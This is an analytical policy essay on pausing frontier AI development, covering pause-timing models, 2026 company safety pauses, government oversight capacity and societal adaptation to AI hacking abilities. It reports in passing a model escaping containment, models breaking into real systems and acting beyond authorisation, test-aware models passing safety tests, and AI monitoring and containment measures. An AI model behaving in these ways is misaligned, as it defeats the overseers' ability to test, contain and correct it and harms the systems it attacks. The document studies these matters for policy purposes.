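Bostrom divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, researchers can study only its predecessors and have to guess which of their methods will still work. Phase 2 is a deliberate wait between that moment and deployment at scale. During this wait, researchers can study the actual system under controlled conditions, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress would be fastest in the first few weeks or months and stay fast for about a year. It would then fall back to its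 Phase 1 rate for several years, because researchers would have solved the easiest problems, and eventually become very slow.

Some invented numbers show why the timing of a delay would matter. Suppose the risk from AGI is 20%, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year before AGI exists but half of it in the first six months afterwards. Delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk to 18%. Waiting six months once AGI exists would instead lower it to 10%. Waiting another year after that, with research back at the old rate, would lower it only to 9%.

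Bostrom's model also includes deaths from other causes during the wait. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy in the model is to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists. In some cases, it is also best to speed up development before that point.

He also considers a company that doesn't know how dangerous its new system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. The company tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of 30%, say, fails the test 30% of the time. Before any test, the average estimate of the risk is 50%. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the estimate to about 20% and a second lowers it to 12%, even without counting the safety work done in between. The company does better if it uses these results to decide when to launch than if it fixes the length of the pause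 in advance. But the tests have to measure the real risk, and a model that recognised a test and behaved well only while it lasted would pass too.

The windfall is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it, and nobody can measure it before AGI exists. Gan checks how much a milder windfall would change the best time to pause. In Gan's scenarios, the company stops capability research for 12 months, moves that compute into safety research, and then resumes its old path a year late. Safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff in half of the cases, and early knowledge loses half its value by the end in half of them.

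| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes happen together, and then by just three points. If the company waits until month 9.2 and neither change happens, the risk under Gan's equations is 24% instead of 15%, an increase of nine points. However, a threefold improvement spread over 18 months is much more gradual than the sudden jump Bostrom expects, so a large, sudden improvement could still justify waiting.

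A ceiling on monthly hazard further limits when a pause can begin, because a pause can't undo an earlier breach. With both changes and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, three times the main scenario's ceiling, the promises are kept only if the pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it began earlier, 12 months of research wouldn't protect the last and most dangerous AI, and if it began later, the company would already have broken the ceiling.

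The AI Futures Project would still rather gain time late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and most able to help with alignment and governance. But the group points out that a late pause may never happen. The government might change its mind, or people might still be arguing about whether AI has automated software engineering when it passes a more dangerous milestone.

Even a small chance that a later pause won't happen undermines the case for waiting. In the last row of the table, an immediate pause lowers the risk by 44.8 points, and the best later pause lowers it by 47.9. Waiting is therefore better only if the later pause is at least 94% as likely to happen as the immediate one, and few political promises are that reliable.

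Starting early also sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. Bostrom worries, however, that people will find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one when it would have helped. Some members of the AI Futures Project think an aggressive slowdown now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference. They agree on starting a moderate trial slowdown immediately and slowing aggressively once AI has roughly automated software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. A moderate trial also seems the best answer to Bostrom's worry, since it would impose little burden and people would have less reason to resent it.

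The two sides are closer than the words "early" and "late" suggest. Gan starts counting months only when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. A pause at month zero would come years after the one proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much. It might come only months before AGI.

### What companies did with their pauses in 2026

Two companies slowed some of their own work in 2026, which gives a little evidence of how they use extra time. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (post-training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying that the company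 had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

Much of the work that followed was security engineering. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that attackers might exploit. Automated classifiers now also check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. After the two weeks, the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller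 runs.

On 20 September, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The August work had left at least one gap. It may have prevented an unknown number of other escapes, but two weeks were clearly not enough to make containment reliable.

During the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as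 those in older industries. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

Along with its six-week delay to pre-training, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. It had already moved dozens of other technical employees to these areas, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Anthropic has also set up restricted clusters of chips for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. For alignment, it is improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and it checks whether a major new method would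 make models harder to monitor before adopting it.

As a rough estimate from Gan's assumptions, six weeks of research would remove about 11% of later hazard with the usual 5% of compute on safety, and about 28% with all compute on safety. Both figures assume that capability research stops for those six weeks, but Anthropic did not stop its own. The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay, because those people can keep working on safety after training resumes.

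Amodei also announced that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is weak evidence about the delay. In the passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, he gives no dates for the fixes, so many may have come before the delay. He calls the number typical of what AI is finding across the industry, and Birchtree's author has seen higher ones from other companies. The count also doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were, and one that exposed a model's weights would matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

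Both companies have described their security work in more detail than any advance in alignment. That is understandable, because engineers can start fixing known vulnerabilities the day a pause begins, but nobody knows what steps would align a superintelligence. Security work is also valuable because it makes models harder to steal and harder to lose control of. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if excellent operations and moderate caution are also enough for much more powerful AI, which he says Amodei asserts without argument.

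The assumption that early knowledge keeps its value also fits security work poorly. A fixed vulnerability stays fixed, but a stronger model may find a different one. Monitoring uses compute for as long as it continues, and OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute of whatever it monitors. If most safety progress is like this, the table rows in which knowledge fades are more realistic than the main scenario, and a year's pause leaves a risk of around 30% instead of 15%.

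The best hope for more durable progress is alignment training that generalises, so that a model behaves well in situations its training didn't cover. Incidents in 2026 are discouraging on this point. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

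Anthropic had already described both flaws in documents about earlier models, but its training had not removed them, at least not in a way that carried over to these tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and a few incidents can't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Carrying good behaviour over to a new situation also differs somewhat from preserving it in a new generation of models. Still, if good behaviour breaks down in an unfamiliar test, there is little reason to expect it to survive in a far more capable successor. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, which is why it depends heavily on containment during training.

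Amodei says that Anthropic will extend its delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This condition is sensible, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met it. Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei himself admits Anthropic still chooses what its safety reports include and omit. Outside evaluators could provide a more convincing test by measuring how often a model misbehaves before and after a period of safety work, in situations they choose and the company has never seen. Repeating such tests over several generations of models would begin to show how productive safety research is and how long its results last.

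## What governments could build in the time

Outside evaluators can find out whether a company's safety research is working, but their findings don't slow AI development unless a government can act on them. To do so, governments would need to be able to assess what the leading models can do, decide whether the danger is acceptable, stop a training run or a release if it isn't, and check that the company has complied. In late 2026 they are best at assessing the models, and even for that they mostly depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

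On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that the world has neither the technical nor the governance tools to do this, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that each company thinks it can't slow down unless the others do.

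### Seeing what the models can do

The US government tests frontier models at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

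Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, roughly $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's staff at more than three times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, although CAISI may have reported some privately. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, enough to outspend CAISI.

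Politics has weakened CAISSI further. In April, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent director, and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics worry that the White House could soften its findings.

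The European Union's AI Office has more legal power than either institute. It belongs to the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on other tasks, such as promoting European AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

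| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can it order a company to withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission, in the EU |

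There is also no standard way to test how safely an AI agent acts in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, but can miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei argued that companies should start doing this voluntarily because laws take time.

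Anthropic did this within about a month. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may object to the redactions publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR had already been working with Anthropic's data, so an evaluator new to the company would probably need longer.

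SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture raises a different problem, because the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

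Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access, and it has far more of them than Anthropic's six evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

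If an experienced evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 20 evaluators to supervise AI companies, or four at each of five companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill would give the centre a permanent legal basis, told a hearing that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, which would pay for 40 at each company. His bill provides $20 million. Money could arrive with the next budget, but recruitment would take longer because people with these skills earn much more in the private sector. Britain needed about three years to build AISI from a task force to its present size.

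### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June shows how Washington now makes these decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but the results had little influence, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department formally made the decision after a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff then pressed the department to help restore access, which took several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because it had similar capabilities.

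The government can decide quickly, but it had published no level of risk that would trigger a shutdown, so companies had no standard to prepare for. If anything, the administration has since made the process more secretive. It has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, and a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will leave decisions to the executive's discretion.

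In the June essay, Amodei proposed a more orderly process, modelled on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. A government agency or a licensed private organisation would have to test every model above a compute threshold for dangers such as hacking and automated AI research. The government would then decide whether each model was safe enough to release, under rules that guard against political favouritism.

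Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The government would review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

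Writing good standards is hard even for people who know the models. Amodei says that when Anthropic fixed the requirements of its own safety policy in advance, minor ones could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Laws are harder to revise than a company's policy, which can change in weeks. That is a good reason to let an agency write the details, although this takes time too. Work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models began in the autumn of 2024, after the AI Act was in force, and the code came out the following July.

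In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they recommend only steps that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came. They say their preferred form of pacing will be impossible unless preparation starts now.

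### Stopping a training run or a release

Governments can already stop some releases, through European Commission withdrawal orders and US export controls. Stopping a company from training a model or using one internally is much harder, because no US law clearly gives the government that power.

Amodei came to support such a power during 2026. In June, he asked only that the government be able to block or reverse deployment, and wrote that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to look less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November he also wanted the government to be able to block internal training and internal use. He added that officials should follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Companies would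 also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a frontier model or started using a new one internally.

Blocking a release and blocking a training run require different evidence. Evaluators can test a finished model before its release, but when a training run begins the model doesn't exist yet, so officials have to rely on its predecessor, smaller experiments and the company's safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises Amodei's rule that safeguards must keep up with capabilities. Officials could apply this rule before a run by testing the most capable existing model. They could also require a company to pause partway through a run and test the partly trained model.

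The power's usefulness depends on how hard it is to invoke. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the bill set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI company's development or deployment, and that it would override significant parts of state law. Amodei wrote in November that federal law should mostly be a floor that states may exceed. Mowshowitz agrees, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he wants Anthropic to explain how testing and auditing would be backed by strong enough enforcement.

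A legal order also has to work in practice. In September, Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents, now and in the future (quoted in ANI, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). It would be useful for a regulator to test this, because an agent that has copied itself to somebody else's computers won't stop when its developer switches off a data centre. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The government is also considering stronger legal protections (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but most frontier training happens in the United States, out of its reach.

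### Checking compliance

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking other systems
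- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reviewers' reports

The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also notes, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't limit how fast a company may advance, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so it could save a future regulator some work.

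Layered controls of this kind mostly help a company learn about itself, but a regulator also needs to know whether the company's reports are true. Mowshowitz finds the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI informative and often embarrassing for the companies, but he can't think of a way to specify such reports that would make them hard for a less willing company to game. Embedded evaluators could compare the reports with internal records, though he says their access has so far fallen short of the original promise because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

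Compliance checks on a single company could start soon after a law passed. Anthropic's June framework would give each company six months to hire at least one independent evaluator. Checks between rival governments would take longer to set up, since the equipment may take up to two years to develop.

### How long laws take

In recent years, frontier AI laws have taken between one and more than five years to go from proposal to force.

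| Law | First proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 52 months, or 64 until fines |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The Californian figure understates how long the process took. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction gives 23 months. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models because it was written a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Rules can also be delayed after a law passes. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due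 in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

Companies release models much faster than legislatures can put laws into effect. When legislators introduced the RAISE Act, OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5. By September 2026, more than three months before the law took effect, the public was using GPT-6 Astra, which came out within weeks of GPT-5.6. A law that regulates a particular kind of model will probably be out of date when it takes effect. Rules will stay current longer if the law creates an agency that can adjust its own thresholds, but this gives officials more discretion, which worries people who distrust them.

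### What governments did after the 2023 pause letter

Some people argue that extra time is worthless without the political will to use it. The years since 2023 are a reasonable test of that claim. The first pause letter, published that year, called for a six-month pause. Governments had 40 months, nearly seven times as long, before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models, acting as agents, had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that alarmed most of Washington.

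Governments used some of the time. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and founded the AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded its own institute. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies and ordered developers to report their largest training runs, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The EU finished its AI Act, and California and New York passed transparency laws. Nearly all of this work improved governments' ability to monitor AI development. By the end of this period, the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI, no agreed threshold for acting and no clear power to stop a training run.

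Voluntary commitments didn't fill the gap. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That argument is serious, but it applies to every company, so it also supports a law. Amodei accepted this in November when he wrote that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

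Comparing Britain with the United States supports the objection. Both had the same warning and 40 months, yet Britain, which has none of the leading companies, now spends about eight times as much as the United States on testing their models. More time would probably have done little for CAISI, whose evaluators were competent but lacked money and influence.

Amodei partly defends the slow start. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and early rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. This explains the lack of detailed safety standards better than it explains a flat budget, because a government can hire evaluators and decide who has the authority to stop a model before it knows what the model will do wrong.

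Incidents changed more in a few months than three years of argument had. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability led to the first government restrictions on American frontier models. The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In September, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, and the accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed. Britain announced another £120 million for AISI after the summer's incidents, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

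Yet in November CAISI still had its old budget and no permanent head. Incidents had given American officials a reason to act, but they still lacked the institutions to do it. Earlier preparation did help where somebody had funded it. METR could help document the Hugging Face incident because it already had the staff and methods. An extra year starting in 2027 might also be more useful than one starting in 2024, because officials now want to do more with it.

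### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, which a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, called a top priority. With 56 seats in the Senate, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. The political scientist Steven Cohen told Newsweek that Trump would veto anything they passed. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, if no Democrat defects. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies technology policy, thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

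Many of the party's members want stricter limits on AI than Amodei does. In September, Representative Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties. Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating his own call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). These demands may make Amodei's proposal look moderate, or they may split the votes that any bill needs.

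In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees four ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures both parties already like, such as better protection of model weights, stricter export controls and perhaps mandatory incident reports. It could attach other measures, especially money for CAISI, to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could hold up nominees whose views on AI they reject. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and which safety tests they never published.

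The veto-proof bills seem best used to fund hiring, because it takes longest and helps with every other ability. Hearings could start almost at once. But Wiblin doesn't think these measures would slow AI enough, and he expects that a rule strong enough to do so will need another shock at least as large as those of 2026.

Congress can move fast after a shock. It created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and within a year the agency had hired more than 50,000 people to screen passengers and luggage. A new AI agency would need far fewer people, but it couldn't train them in a few weeks.

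Wiblin therefore wants experts to draft legislation now, while they have time to think. He expects that after a severe incident, the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI, the public will be angrier, and politicians may see interference with AI companies as good in itself. He guesses that better-informed groups will rally around a simple demand to ban superintelligence. Legislators would then need a text that already defines superintelligence, names the agency in charge and sets out how a company can appeal.

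## What the rest of society could prepare

Hospitals, banks, software developers and local governments can prepare for more capable AI without waiting for Congress. They usually get some warning, because a dangerous ability tends to appear first in one company's best model and reach everyone else months later.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this interval the adaptation buffer. It begins with the first frontier model that has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and ends when that ability is widely available. In between, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

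Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever. Keeping it out would get harder every year, because matching an earlier model keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

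Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for longer, and researchers can forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it, so that preparation starts sooner.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to reduce the harm that an AI ability does once it has spread. They group the measures for this into avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely; defence, which stops the use from doing damage; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. A blog post of the same title on onepercentrule gives as examples of remedy a city that can restart its electricity after a total shutdown and a country willing to rerun an election that deepfakes swung.

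The buffer is currently short. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues put Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, slightly more than the four to seven months given earlier for open-weight models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking. If these lags apply to it, comparable open models should arrive between August and December 2026, so the buffer for Mythos has ended or will end soon.

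Slowing the frontier can shorten the buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability would reach the frontier in January 2028 and open models that September. A new rule delays the leading companies by a year. It also delays open developers by six months, because they have less to copy. The ability then reaches the frontier in January 2029 and open models in March, so the buffer shrinks from eight months to two. Anyone who began preparing before 2028 still gains six months.

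Those early starters matter because many defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. If the buffer lasts eight months, work on a defence that takes three years to build has to begin 28 months before any model has the ability it guards against.

### Project Glasswing

The best test of the idea so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software first.

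Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser.

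Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 by May. They confirmed that 91% of the ones they examined were real and 62% were serious.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details others needed to check its claims. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism by saying that most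 of the reports were still within the usual 90-day window for fixing a flaw before publishing it.

The 90 days passed long ago, and the numbers have not improved much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

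That comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 appear to be candidates, which Anthropic (2026) defines on its dashboard as any crashes or suspected flaws that Claude produces, before anyone has checked them. The ledger may also miss many fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Neither count includes most of what the partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells information about vulnerabilities. Still, even 421 fixes is a small result for five months of work on software that much of the internet depends on.

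Some of the findings are also less serious than Claude rated them. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In October, Anthropic started a service that sends findings to willing maintainers before people have checked them. The maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data in billions of devices, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

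The main shortage is people. Of 23 critical open-source projects in a report described by Tom's Hardware, 11 have only one or two maintainers, many of them badly paid or unpaid. Companies that own their code and employ programmers do much better. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with an older, publicly available Claude model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That would pay 175 maintainers $200,000 each for a year, which might do more good than another 10,000 vulnerability findings.

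A patch also does nothing until people install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. An Anthropic researcher found a bug in Linux, the operating system on most servers, that could let an attacker take over some machines remotely. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but two major versions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers and saw that others were already scanning for them. Nobody had reported mass attacks by early November.

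Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, in June. In May it had written that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. The new safeguards were therefore at most a few weeks old when the White House took the model offline because of a reported way to bypass them. For about two months only defenders could use a model of this kind, and for a longer period after that, attackers had to get past safeguards first.

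So far, the feared wave of attacks on these flaws hasn't come. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued vulnerabilities and knows of attacks on two. But such counts miss undetected attacks, and finding new flaws is getting cheaper. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working ways for an ordinary user to seize full control of a Linux computer, at about $1,300 each. A hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. If open models could do the same, ordinary criminals could afford it.

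### The November outages

Hurried patching can cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for over four hours. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find the flaws a month earlier, and some systems did not come back online after the update.

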